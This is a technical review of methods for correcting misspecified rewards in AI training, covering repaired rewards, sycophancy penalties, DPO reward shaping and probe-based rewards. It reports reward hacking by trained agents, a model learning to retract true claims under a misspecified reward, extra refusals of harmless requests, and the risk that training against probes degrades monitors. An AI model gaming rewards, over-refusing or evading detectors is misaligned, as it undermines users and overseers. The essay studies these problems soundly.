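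A path of this kind contains more information about the feature than a demonstration of the whole task, because a path through 20 positions orders all 190 pairs of them. Bobu and Tomlin tested the method on a physical arm with seven joints and in a simulated study with users. The method needed less data than one that learned the reward directly from raw states, and the reward it learned generalised better. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a fuller account of the method, reports that participants could teach useful features this way and found the procedure intuitive.

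The person still has to know which feature is missing and be able to demonstrate it at different levels. This is easy for distance from a laptop. For flattery, the person could write answers ranging from fawning to neutral, but the answers would have to be the same in every other respect. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) instead learns a reward directly from states, so nobody has to teach the features one by one. In its experiments, the older method received ten demonstrations for each missing feature.

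### Learning the correction without naming it

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy reward but let a neural network learn g. The network assigns a correction to each transition, which consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), repeats four steps:

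1. Train a policy on the proxy plus the current correction, which is zero at first.
2. Collect episodes from this policy and from a reference policy, such as an older controller that behaves safely but not very well.
3. Ask which episode in each pair is better.
4. Fit the correction again to all the answers so far.

Pairing the two policies exposes exploits, because a policy that uses a loophole will score well on the proxy but look bad next to the reference.

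A comparison that contradicts the proxy still leaves a choice. Training can raise the reward of the better episode or lower that of the worse one. PBRR's loss favours lowering:

L(g) = L_pref + λ₁ · L⁺ + λ₂ · L⁻

Here g(τ) is the discounted sum of the corrections along an episode τ, and the three terms are

- L_pref, the standard preference loss, which is small when the proxy plus g predicts people's choices
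- L⁺, the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly
- L⁻, the average of g(τ)² for the preferred episode in each pair that the proxy ranks wrongly

In the invented boat race, finishing returned 8.1 and circling returned 10, but a person prefers the finish. Adding 3 to the finish and subtracting 3 from the circling both put the finish ahead by 1.1, so L_pref is the same. But L⁻ is 9 for adding and 0 for subtracting. Subtracting also has the advantage that it can put circling behind other honest behaviour that nobody has compared yet, such as a slower finish worth 7.5.

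This preference for subtraction makes sense if the proxy's errors mostly give too much reward, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue they do in most known examples of reward hacking. Because this assumption may be wrong, they reduce λ₁ and λ₂ each round, so the comparisons gradually have more influence on the weights.

They tested PBRR in four environments where earlier researchers had found reward hacking.

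| Environment | Fault in the proxy | What an agent trained on it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | counts the cost of treatment instead of health | saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Motorway traffic | rewards average speed | blocks the slip road so that other cars can't join |
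| Watering tomatoes in a grid | counts tomatoes that look watered | uses a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered |

By the end of training, PBRR matched or beat every alternative in all four environments. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and Residual Reward Modeling, a 2025 method that also learns an additive correction but uses the standard loss and no reference policy. After two updates, PBRR was well ahead in every environment except traffic, where learning from scratch did equally well. Its final policies beat the reference policies in every environment. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed L⁺ and L⁻, performance became less stable and average returns fell.

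These results are stronger than those for CB-RM and SARM because the researchers trained policies on the corrected reward and measured them by the true one. But each result is an average over only three runs, and the preferences were simulated from the true reward with the Bradley-Terry formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that asking experts would have cost too much. A real doctor would have to compare two insulin records of 5,760 steps each, and might be less consistent than the simulation.

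They also prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the judges never make mistakes and that they compare episodes by how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour. The guarantee is also weak if the reference policy is poor, although in the experiments PBRR did well even with a randomly initialised one.

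PBRR does not need a list of concepts, because g can depend on anything in a transition. In the rug example, it could learn to penalise covering the dirt even if nobody had thought of rugs, as long as the state recorded what happened to the dirt. If the state contained only the visible dirt, PBRR would fail for the same reason as a concept reward. PBRR is therefore limited by what the system observes, which includes many more things than a list of concepts.

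The drawback is that a person can't check the correction by reading it. In the traffic environment, g might penalise blocking the slip road, or it might penalise any slow car near the slip road, including one that is slowing down to let others in. Both rules would fit many of the same comparisons. A designer can try to guess the rule from the transitions with the most negative corrections, but can't edit it as one could edit a weight. There is also no simple way to remove the effect of a judge's mistake from g.

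All four faults in these environments have names, so a designer who already knew about them could have written the corrections by hand. The experiments don't include a hand-written concept reward, so they don't show how much better or worse PBRR would do than one. The two approaches could also be combined by learning g first and then fitting concepts to it. Any part of g that the concepts didn't explain would show where to look for a missing concept.

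Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained policies on the repaired rewards for longer than PBRR had. Performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic environments, but eventually got worse in the insulin environment. A designer using a concept reward could look for the term that the policy had started to exploit, whereas a designer using PBRR would have to collect new comparisons from that policy to find the problem.

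## Subtracting an unwanted concept from a language model's reward

A developer who already knows what is wrong with a reward, for example that it favours flattery, does not need new comparisons to learn a correction. The developer can score each answer for flattery and subtract a multiple of that score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

Here, s measures how strongly the answer y to the prompt x expresses the unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty, which is a correction rather than guidance.

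### Dividing a concept out of the policy

Training with a drift penalty maximises the average of r − β · log[π/π_base]. For each prompt, one policy does this best:

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = β · log[π*/π_base] + β · log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

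β · log Z − β · (average of log[π/π*] over answers from π)

The average in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy can do as well as π*.

Training thus multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales. Replacing r by r − λs gives

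π_new ∝ π_base · exp(r/β) / exp(λs/β)

so the penalty divides the concept out of the policy. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, call this "explaining away" a concept. They treat the reward as a sum of terms, one for each concept that people liked in the answers. If one of the terms is flattery and s equals that term, λ = 1 removes it exactly. A smaller λ leaves some of the reward for flattery in place, and a larger one makes flattery costly.

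Suppose β is 0.5 and the base policy is equally likely to give a flattering answer or a plain one.

| | Flattering answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward r | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Flattery score s | 1 | 0 |
| exp(r/β) | e⁴ = 54.6 | e³ = 20.1 |
| Probability after training | 73% | 27% |
| Reward with λ = 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| exp(r′/β) | e^2.4 = 11.0 | e³ = 20.1 |
| Probability after training | 35% | 65% |

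Now suppose that s measures agreement with the user, and the user has said the Earth goes round the Sun. As before, the agreeing answer has a reward of 2.0 and a score of 1, and the contradicting answer has a reward of 1.5 and a score of 0, so the penalty cuts the probability of the correct answer from 73% to 35%. The formula uses only r and s, and neither indicates whether the user was right. A developer therefore needs either a score that separates agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones, or a way to apply the penalty only where the claim is false.

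### Concepts that occur together

Bhalla and colleagues assume that the concepts in the reward are statistically independent. The division above is exact without this assumption, but if the concepts are dependent, the correction may also change things the developer did not intend to.

Suppose a base policy uses bold text in half of its answers and tables in half, and usually uses both or neither. The developer has a perfect detector for bold text and penalises it enough to cut the weight of every answer containing it to a fifth.

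| Answer contains | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| bold and tables | 40% | 13% |
| bold only | 10% | 3% |
| tables only | 10% | 17% |
| neither | 40% | 67% |

Bold text falls from 50% to 17%, as intended. Tables also fall, from 50% to 30%, although the penalty has nothing to do with tables. If the two habits had been independent, with each row starting at 25%, tables would have stayed at 50%. The detector in the example makes no mistakes, so a better detector would not prevent this off-target effect.

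### A probe for sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) penalised it with a probe that reads the reward model's own activations. The idea was that a reward model may represent sycophancy internally even while rewarding it.

Papadatos and Freedman trained the probe on about 400 examples. At the layer they chose, it classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. An early version, trained only on opinion questions where the assistant either agreed or disagreed with the user, gave a positive sycophancy score to any agreement, even with plain facts, as in the example of the Earth and the Sun. They then added questions with right answers, about whether a film review was positive or negative, and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

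They chose λ so that, across different answers to the same prompt, the penalty's standard deviation was 0.75 times that of the original reward. If the reward had a standard deviation of 2 and the probe's score had one of 3, λ would be 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. This keeps the penalty's influence smaller than the original reward's, whatever units the probe uses.

The test used best-of-N selection instead of reinforcement learning. The user said they liked a poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. A language model then wrote up to 32 comments on the poem, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. GPT-4 then judged how often a stated opinion made the comment more positive. The gap between the results for "like" and "dislike" measures sycophancy.

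On 300 poems, selecting by a 13-billion-parameter model's original reward widened the gap as N grew, while selecting by the corrected reward narrowed it. With a smaller reward model trained only on synthetic preferences, the original reward already narrowed the gap, and the penalty narrowed it further. Developers should therefore check whether a reward favours sycophancy before correcting it.

The poem test resembles part of the probe's training data, in which the sycophantic comments were clearly positive or negative and the others were neutral. A probe that had only learned to detect strong opinions would do well on that data, and penalising strong opinions might also narrow the gap. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure whether the selected comments were otherwise as good. Best-of-32 selection is also a mild form of optimisation, because it only picks from answers the model already writes.

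### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how large the penalty has to be if training is not to make a model more sycophantic than it was. Take a prompt that contains a false claim, and divide the base policy's answers into those that agree with it and those that do not. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the average over the rest. With β as the drift penalty, the smallest sufficient λ is

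λ* = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀))

In the flattery example, this is 0.5 × log(e⁴/e³) = 0.5. The two answers then have the same corrected reward, and flattery returns to its original 50%. The λ of 0.8 was larger than necessary to keep training from amplifying flattery, so it pushed the rate below 50%.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training, among all policies that agree with the false claim no more often than the base policy does. The penalty subtracts the same amount of reward from every agreeing answer, so it shifts probability from those answers to the others without changing the relative probabilities within either group.

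The formula averages exp(r/β) instead of r because a few answers with very high rewards can dominate training. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 1 and the tenth has a reward of 4, while every correcting answer has a reward of 1.5. Correcting has the higher average reward, 1.5 compared with 1.3 for agreeing. But with a drift penalty of β = 0.5, m₁ is 0.9e² + 0.1e⁸ = 305 and m₀ is e³ = 20. Training will make the rare agreeing answers with a reward of 4 much more likely, and so make the model more sycophantic. Preventing this takes a λ of 1.36. With β = 10, training would hardly change the policy and would slightly favour correction.

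The penalty applies only to prompts with a false claim, so it would not punish the model for agreeing about the Earth and the Sun. Somebody has to identify those prompts, which is easy when researchers build them from quiz questions with known answers, but much harder when a user implies a claim through how they frame a question. Working out λ separately for each prompt would also be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues derive a single λ for all prompts with false claims. It prevents amplification on average, but sycophancy may still rise on some prompts.

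Shapira and colleagues tested the account of amplification, but not the correction. For each of many quiz questions in which the user made a false suggestion, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. They acknowledge that any real detector of agreement makes mistakes, which optimisation could exploit in a training run with the penalty.

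### Predicting what preference data will teach

A developer can subtract a concept only after noticing that the reward contains it. Bhalla and colleagues, including researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, search the preference data for possible concepts to subtract before training. They studied Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 comparisons that the Allen Institute for AI uses to train its Olmo models.

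The method runs a sparse autoencoder over both answers in every comparison and groups features that tend to be active together. For each group, it counts the features active in the preferred answer, subtracts the number active in the rejected one, and divides by the size of the group. If a group about refusing has four features, with three active in the preferred answer and one in the rejected answer, the comparison's score for that group is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

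The method then sorts the comparisons by topic and checks whether a group of features scores higher in one topic than in the rest of the dataset. It subtracts the average for the rest because preferred answers may be longer and activate more features of every kind. It assigns topics based on both answers, without regard to which one people preferred, because otherwise the sorting would already contain the result the method is meant to test.

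Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci with DPO and compared its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed (an R² of 0.9). A related method starts from the prompts and looks for features that the preferred answers add only in certain contexts, such as questions about physics. Its R² was 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that many of these contexts were too rare to affect the model much, often making up only about 0.1% of the data each.

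An R² of 0.9 is high, but the prompts in this check came from Dolci, and the researchers measured both the prediction and the outcome with autoencoder features, so it is weak evidence that the features have the right names. Tests of the model's behaviour are better evidence. The features suggested that training on Dolci makes models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and in safety tests the share of harmful responses did rise, from 15.7% before DPO to 21.7% after.

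### Four ways to keep a trait out

Bhalla and colleagues compare four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted concept:

- Reward shaping subtracts the concept's score from the reward. In their usage, the term covers corrections, not just potential-based shaping.
- Data filtering removes comparisons, or single words, that would teach the concept.
- Activation steering adds a direction for the concept to the model's activations during training. Answers with the concept are then already likely, so training has less to teach. The developer removes the addition afterwards.
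- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the concept, such as a request to use many emojis. The instruction accounts for the emojis in the training answers, and the developer leaves it out when people use the model.

DPO has no separate reward to subtract from, so reward shaping changes its loss to

−log σ( β · Δ + λ · (s⁺ − s⁻) )

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the concept scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Δ is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, and it starts at 0. Ordinary DPO then gives the comparison a probability of σ(0) = 0.5 and pushes towards the preferred answer with a strength of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the preferred answer is more flattering and λ · (s⁺ − s⁻) is 2, the probability is already σ(2) = 0.88 and the push shrinks to 0.12. Flattery has accounted for most of the preference, so the model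 has little left to learn from it. If the rejected answer is the more flattering one, the term is −2 and the push grows to 0.88.

To check that the methods work, the researchers rewrote about 5% of the examples in the data to plant five traits, one at a time: mentioning goblins, cheerfulness, avoiding a position on contested questions, formal language and overconfidence. They also had to plant the traits in the earlier stage of training, where the model imitates written answers, because DPO struggles to teach a behaviour that the model never shows. All four methods made the traits much less common. Filtering single words was unsurprisingly less reliable for broad traits such as overconfidence, which don't depend on a few particular words.

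This was an easy test because GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the planted examples and the separate examples the researchers used to build their detectors. The detectors were nearly perfect on held-out text of the same kind, but a developer looking for a trait in ordinary data would not have examples that so closely matched the text being searched.

### One formatting habit at a time

The next test used habits that Dolci teaches without any help: bold text, em dashes, emojis, horizontal rules and tables. The researchers targeted one habit in each training run and counted all five in the model's answers by searching for the relevant characters, so the result did not depend on a judge. They reported recovery, which is

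(rate after ordinary DPO − rate with the correction) / (rate after ordinary DPO − rate before DPO)

If bold text appeared in 20% of answers before DPO and 60% after, a correction that brought it down to 30% would remove 30 of the 40 percentage points DPO added, a recovery of 75%.

Filtering single tokens and reward shaping reduced formatting most consistently, generally with little loss of accuracy on reasoning and knowledge tests. But this ranking depends on how much the other four formatting habits fell when the researchers targeted one. A developer who wants plainer answers in general would consider that a success, but for one who wants to remove emojis and keep tables, it would be an off-target effect.

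All the methods had strong off-target effects. Filtering with a linear probe for one habit also suppressed the others, and Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the probe had in effect learned to detect style in general. They had tried to prevent this by including answers with one other habit among the negative examples, such as answers with em dashes but no bold for the bold-text probe. That was apparently not enough, perhaps because the probe was never trained to distinguish bold text from tables. Some of the off-target suppression could also come from habits that occur together, as in the example with the perfect detector, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

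Filtering and reward shaping had smaller effects on the other habits when they used features from a sparse autoencoder, but they also reduced formatting less overall. The reduction was probably smaller because autoencoders often split a concept into several narrow features. One feature might respond to bold text in Markdown and another to bold text in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. The researchers used a single feature for each habit, so the penalty would miss any bold text that activates a different one. Adding up all the features for a habit might fix this, but they did not try it.

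### Refusals in four models

DPO made all four models in the next test more likely to answer harmful requests. Three were trained on Dolci, and the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 was trained on an earlier AI2 dataset. The researchers wanted to restore refusals of harmful requests and, if possible, strengthen them, so they made λ negative, which added reward for refusing.

Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful responses, which should be low, followed by the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered, which should be high.

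| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Steering | Filtering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 / 89.6 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 9.4 / 91.6 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 1.4 / 80.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 88.8 | 21.7 / 98.8 | 5.9 / 82.0 | 15.6 / 96.0 | 4.0 / 84.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90.0 | 14.3 / 100 | 11.6 / 99.6 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 3.4 / 96.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88.4 | 19.7 / 97.6 | 17.9 / 98.4 | 5.0 / 94.0 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

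Reward shaping produced the fewest harmful responses in all four models, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary DPO. But it also made all four models refuse more harmless requests than ordinary DPO did, and three of them refused more than they had before DPO. Bhalla and colleagues write that reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests while keeping refusals of harmless ones low, but these figures don't support the second half of that claim.

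Filtering, which dropped the 5% of comparisons that most strongly favoured compliance over refusal, looks better on this measure. In every case, the filtered model did at least as well as the model before DPO on both harmful and harmless requests. For Tulu 3, switching from filtering to reward shaping would prevent about 5 more harmful responses per 100 harmful requests but cause about 8 more refusals per 100 harmless ones. That may be worth it for a model that strangers will attack, but probably not for an office assistant.

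The comparison is not quite fair to reward shaping, because a weaker penalty might have given results closer to those of filtering. The researchers tried four penalty strengths on the two smaller models and report the best, which was the strongest, but they tried only one on the two larger models. Being able to choose the strength is an advantage of reward shaping, because it can push a model further towards refusal than the data would, whereas filtering can only stop the data from teaching compliance.

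The way the researchers measured refusal may explain some of the unnecessary refusals. They found the direction in the model's activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then scored each answer by how far its activations pointed in that direction. This score may partly reflect whether the subject seems dangerous. A penalty or bonus based on it could then teach the model to refuse harmless questions about such subjects as well as harmful requests.

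Steering gave uneven results. At first the researchers steered the preferred answers away from refusal, so that training would compensate by teaching the model to refuse more. Afterwards, the refusal direction had less influence on the model, which suggests that training had bypassed the intervention. They then steered the rejected answers towards refusal, so that the steering would account for the refusals that the data taught the model to avoid. On Tulu 3, this lowered harmful responses from 17.9% to 8.8%, and the model still answered 98.8% of harmless requests, the highest share of any method on that model. Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve refusals, so the researchers left it out.

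### Sycophancy and other faint signals

Reward shaping did little to reduce sycophancy in general. On a set of 15 sycophancy tests, Llama 3.1 8B already scored high before DPO, and DPO changed the score only slightly. A stronger penalty returned sycophancy to about its level before DPO. Raising the penalty further did not change sycophancy, but accuracy on the other tests fell.

This seems to contradict the worked example, in which a larger λ could make flattery as rare as the developer liked, but the formula describes the best policy for a given reward, and DPO learns only from a fixed set of comparisons. If the two answers in a comparison are equally sycophantic, s⁺ − s⁻ is zero and the penalty disappears, however large λ is. Bhalla and colleagues found few clearly sycophantic answers in Dolci outside physics, so a very large λ would mostly magnify small score differences. Some of these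 may be unrelated to sycophancy, which could explain the loss of accuracy. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers might do better, because some of those answers would be more sycophantic than others.

The result also shows a limit of aiming only to prevent amplification. A penalty like the one Shapira and colleagues derive would return this model to its level before DPO, which was already high.

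The researchers then tried to remove four behaviours that Dolci teaches only in certain contexts. They tested each with 100 prompts. In the table, lower is better, and the last two columns give the best result and the method that produced it.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best correction | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% | reward shaping |
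| Crude clichés in fan fiction (1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | keyword filter |
| Invented links on sensitive subjects | 37 | 412 | 354 | link filter |
| Praise for the user in physics answers (1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | reward shaping |

Only the fall in invented links was statistically significant. This fall reversed only about 15% of the increase, and it apparently came from a filter that removed 9,732 comparisons because their preferred answers contained links. With reward shaping, the number of invented links never fell below 399, and at the weakest setting it rose to 429.

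In physics, reward shaping undid 44% of the increase in praise, although with so few prompts this could be chance. One comparison from the data suggests why the behaviour is hard to remove. A user complains that nobody will explain what a photon is. The preferred answer begins by telling the user that their frustration is justified, then sets out to explain. The rejected answer gives a short definition, and the rest of it praises that definition. A judge could easily prefer the first answer in spite of its flattery. Filtering would remove the whole comparison, including any information it contains about good explanations. Reward shaping keeps the comparison and discounts only the part of the preference that flattery can explain, so in principle it suits such cases better.

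The researchers probably targeted the fan fiction at the wrong stage of training. Their filters removed at most 0.3% of the comparisons, but the researchers found a much larger group of similar stories in the data from the earlier stage, where the model learns to imitate written answers. The model had therefore been trained on the genre before DPO began, and other stories among the comparisons may have reinforced it.

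To address the problem of context, the researchers tried penalizing benchmark recognition only where the prompt and the answer both matched the unwanted pattern. They applied a fixed adjustment to the matching comparisons, which lowered the rate from 25% to 23%. Raising the adjustment from 2 to 5 made no further difference.

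## Rewarding a concept read from a model's own activations

A penalty on flattery or bold text adjusts an existing reward, but some aims have no reward that is easy to compute. Training a language model to stop making false claims, known as hallucinations, would require someone to check every claim in every answer, and a long factual answer can contain more than 60. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) instead make concepts the main objective. They use probes on a model's activations to estimate whether a claim is false and whether the model has corrected it properly, and they use the second estimate as the reward. The researchers all work at Goodfire, an interpretability company with an interest in showing that such readings are useful in training.

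### From a doubtful claim to a reward

The method trains Gemma-3-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, in six steps:

1. The model answers a question about a subject such as law, medicine or somebody's life.
2. A probe finds the stretches of text that each make one checkable claim.
3. A second probe estimates the probability that each claim is false, and flags the claim if this is at least 0.7.
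4. A prompt tells the model that a student wrote the text and a grader doubted the claim. The model chooses to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage to follow it.
5. A third probe grades corrections and a fourth grades retractions, by estimating the probability that the passage deals with the error.
6. Reinforcement learning makes passages with high grades more likely.

In one answer, the model wrote that the European Commission blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business in 2005. The Commission did block the deal, but in 2019. The trained model wrote instead that it wasn't aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005. This counts as a successful retraction, although it doesn't give the reader the right year, as a correction would have.

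The two grading probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the passage. The same copy also judges, in words, whether the passage is readable and specific. The reward is

- −0.2 if the passage is unreadable or badly formatted
- 0 if it is vague, mentions the grader or doesn't do what the model had chosen to do
- the probe's estimate for any other correction, kept between 0.1 and 0.95
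- 0.65 × (estimate − λ) for any other retraction, with the bracket kept between the same limits

A correction that fails a stricter test of specificity earns at most 0.65.

Retracting is easier than correcting, so λ makes it less rewarding when the model does it too often. Training aims for 40% retractions and updates λ at each step:

λ_new = λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

Suppose both probes give an estimate of 0.8 and λ is 0.1. A correction earns 0.8 and a retraction earns 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455. If half the passages are retractions, λ rises to 0.12 and the same retraction earns 0.442.

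The results during training show why this was necessary. The table gives the share of correctly flagged false claims that the model dealt with successfully, averaged over three runs.

| Training steps | Corrected | Retracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 12.9% | 17.1% |
| 60 | 2.6% | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| 96 | 9.9% | 20.9% | 30.8% |
| 360 | 16.5% | 35.7% | 52.2% |

After 60 steps the model had learned to retract nearly everything. Over the remaining 300 steps the total did not rise, but the model replaced some retractions with corrections, which are more useful to a reader.

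### Where the probes get their labels

The probes were trained on grades from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Gemini extracted about 5 million claims from 77,000 of Gemma's answers, checked each claim twice and found 23% of them false. It also graded about 659,000 of Gemma's attempts to repair false claims and accepted only 14.7% of them. Strictly speaking, then, the probes detect whether Gemini would judge a claim false or accept a repair.

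Prasad and colleagues argue that a model can represent whether a claim is true without using that information when it writes. As evidence, they had the untrained Gemma write 256 repairs for each flagged claim and compared two ways of choosing one. The probes' choice dealt with the error about 34% of the time, compared with 22% when Gemma chose by giving each repair a written score from 1 to 10. But the probes had learned from hundreds of thousands of graded repairs, while Gemma had no such training as a judge, so the gap doesn't measure only the information Gemma represents but doesn't use.

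*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) found related signals in other models. Fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer were enough to predict whether an answer would be correct. Switching off such neurons in one layer cut a model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to 37.0%, but changed its scores on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points. These results support the idea that models represent how well their reasoning is going more strongly than the idea that they represent which facts are true.

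### What the 58% consists of

The main reported result, a 58% fall in hallucinations on 999 new questions, is for a system in which the probes monitor the trained model as it writes. When the probes flag a claim, the model writes 32 candidate passages, each of which corrects, retracts or keeps the claim. The system takes the most common choice and uses the passage with the highest probe score for that choice. It inserts any correction or retraction directly after the claim, and the model continues from there.

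The published counts make it possible to follow the fall through each stage.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, without insertions | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model, with insertions in the text | 9.6 | 35 |
| After allowing for what the insertions repair | 7.4 | 13 |

The 35 points come from claims the model no longer makes. If an early correction establishes that a court case was about company records, the model is less likely to later invent details about a logging raid. Insertions may also make the model more careful in general.

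The last row is calculated from the 9.6 false claims still in the text. The probes caught 5.4 of them, and the model repaired 3.1 of those, correcting 1.2 and retracting 1.9. It also withdrew or "corrected" 0.9 true claims that the probes had flagged by mistake, so the total is 9.6 − 3.1 + 0.9 = 7.4. The repaired claims remain in the text, each followed by its correction or retraction, but the count excludes them.

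Much of the fall does not depend on reinforcement learning. The next table splits the results of four systems, averaged over three runs, in the same way.

| System | Model itself | Effect on later text | Repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, with insertions | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Trained model, no insertions | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31 |
| Trained model, with insertions | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
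| The same, best of 32 passages | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

With the probes and insertions alone, the untrained model gets 31 of the 58 points. Goodfire's web page about the work, *Features as Rewards*, acknowledges that inserting text accounts for a good part of the effect regardless of how good the repairs are. Reinforcement learning adds about 26 points, and choosing the best of 32 passages adds about one.

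Those 26 points are still a substantial gain. Prasad and colleagues also tried ordinary supervised training on the data they used for the grading probes. It achieved 39% with insertions and 10% without, compared with 57% and 31% for reinforcement learning. However, they evaluated only one supervised run.

Only the first 10 points remain when someone uses the trained model without the probes. The reward applied only to repairs, so practice at repairing errors seems to have made the model slightly less likely to make errors in its original answers. But it still makes nearly 16 false claims per answer.

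### True claims that the model takes back

In use, with insertions in the text, the flagging probe had a precision of 0.85 (85% of the claims it flagged were false) and a recall of 0.56 (it flagged 56% of the false claims). Without insertions, precision was 0.88 and recall was 0.61.

When the probe flags a true claim, the model should keep the claim. With insertions, the untrained model kept such claims 29% to 44% of the time. After training, it almost never kept them, and in the best-of-32 runs it never did.

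The reward explains this, because none of its rules gives the model anything for keeping a claim, while a readable and specific correction earns at least 0.1 even if the probe's estimate is close to zero. The grading probes are unlikely to detect the problem either, because their training data contained only repairs of claims that Gemini had found false. The reward is therefore misspecified, in the sense used for the boat race, because it is appropriate only when the flag is right, and the model learned to act as if the flag were always right.

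The overall fall would have been 63%, about 5 points larger, if the model had kept every true claim that the probe flagged. The designers could also label repairs of true claims, and reward the model for leaving those claims alone.

Bad repairs can also spoil the rest of an answer. When asked about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model corrected a detail and later wrote that it had never heard of the case. From then on, it alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. About 3% of answers derailed in this way.

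### Side effects and cost

A model could avoid false claims by making fewer claims overall. Without insertions, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so making fewer claims does not explain the 10-point improvement. With insertions, the trained model made 59.1. At the original error rate, making 4.5 fewer claims would remove only about 1.2 false ones, a small part of the reduction in false claims.

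The trained model scored within a point of the original on nine of ten standard benchmarks. On the tenth, MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, its score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, so Goodfire slightly overstates the result in reporting no degradation. The mathematics results are not very informative, because the researchers' set-up seems to have missed many correct answers. They measured 23.3% for the original Gemma on the MATH benchmark, where Gemma's developers had reported 83.8%.

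The probes were much cheaper to run than Gemini would have been. The first 300 training steps needed about 9.8 million grades. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini would have cost $344,064, at $35 per thousand web searches. Computing the rewards with probes took 128 graphics processors 12.43 hours and cost $3,818, at $2.40 an hour per processor.

This ratio of 90 to 1 excludes the cost of labeling the probes' training data. Gemini checked the 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, which takes about a million requests, and then graded the 659,000 repairs. At the same price, and assuming one search per request, that comes to roughly $58,000. Including this cost, the first training run would be five to six times cheaper than using Gemini throughout. Later runs could reuse the probes and get closer to the full saving. The researchers point out that training might have needed fewer steps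 with more accurate grades.

### The same grader at both ends

Gemini also produced the final results, using the same prompts and search tools it used for the training labels. If Gemini tends to reject true claims about obscure people, for example, the probes will have learned to do the same, the model will have learned to retract those claims, and the evaluation will have counted the retractions as successes.

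The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, repeating the web searches themselves, but they don't report how often they agreed with Gemini. They also had Gemini choose between pairs of answers without identifying which model wrote each, and it chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. This suggests that training did not make the answers noticeably worse, but it relies on the same judge. Human fact-checks of a few dozen complete answers would be better evidence than either.

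### Learning to satisfy the detector

Many researchers object to this kind of training on principle. A probe's score can rise because the model's repairs have improved or because the model has drifted towards text that the probe overrates, and reinforcement learning rewards both equally. A policy rewarded by a detector may therefore learn to score well without acquiring the property that the detector was supposed to detect.

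Developers could then lose the detector as well. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a question posted on an online forum, objects that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. This matters a great deal if developers hope to use the same probes to monitor the finished model, as Goodfire does.

Prasad and colleagues give three replies. The first is that the probe reads a frozen copy of the model. The copy's weights never change, so changes inside the model being trained can't alter the reading of a given passage, and the model can raise its reward only by writing something different. The probe can still overrate some text, as any fixed reward model can.

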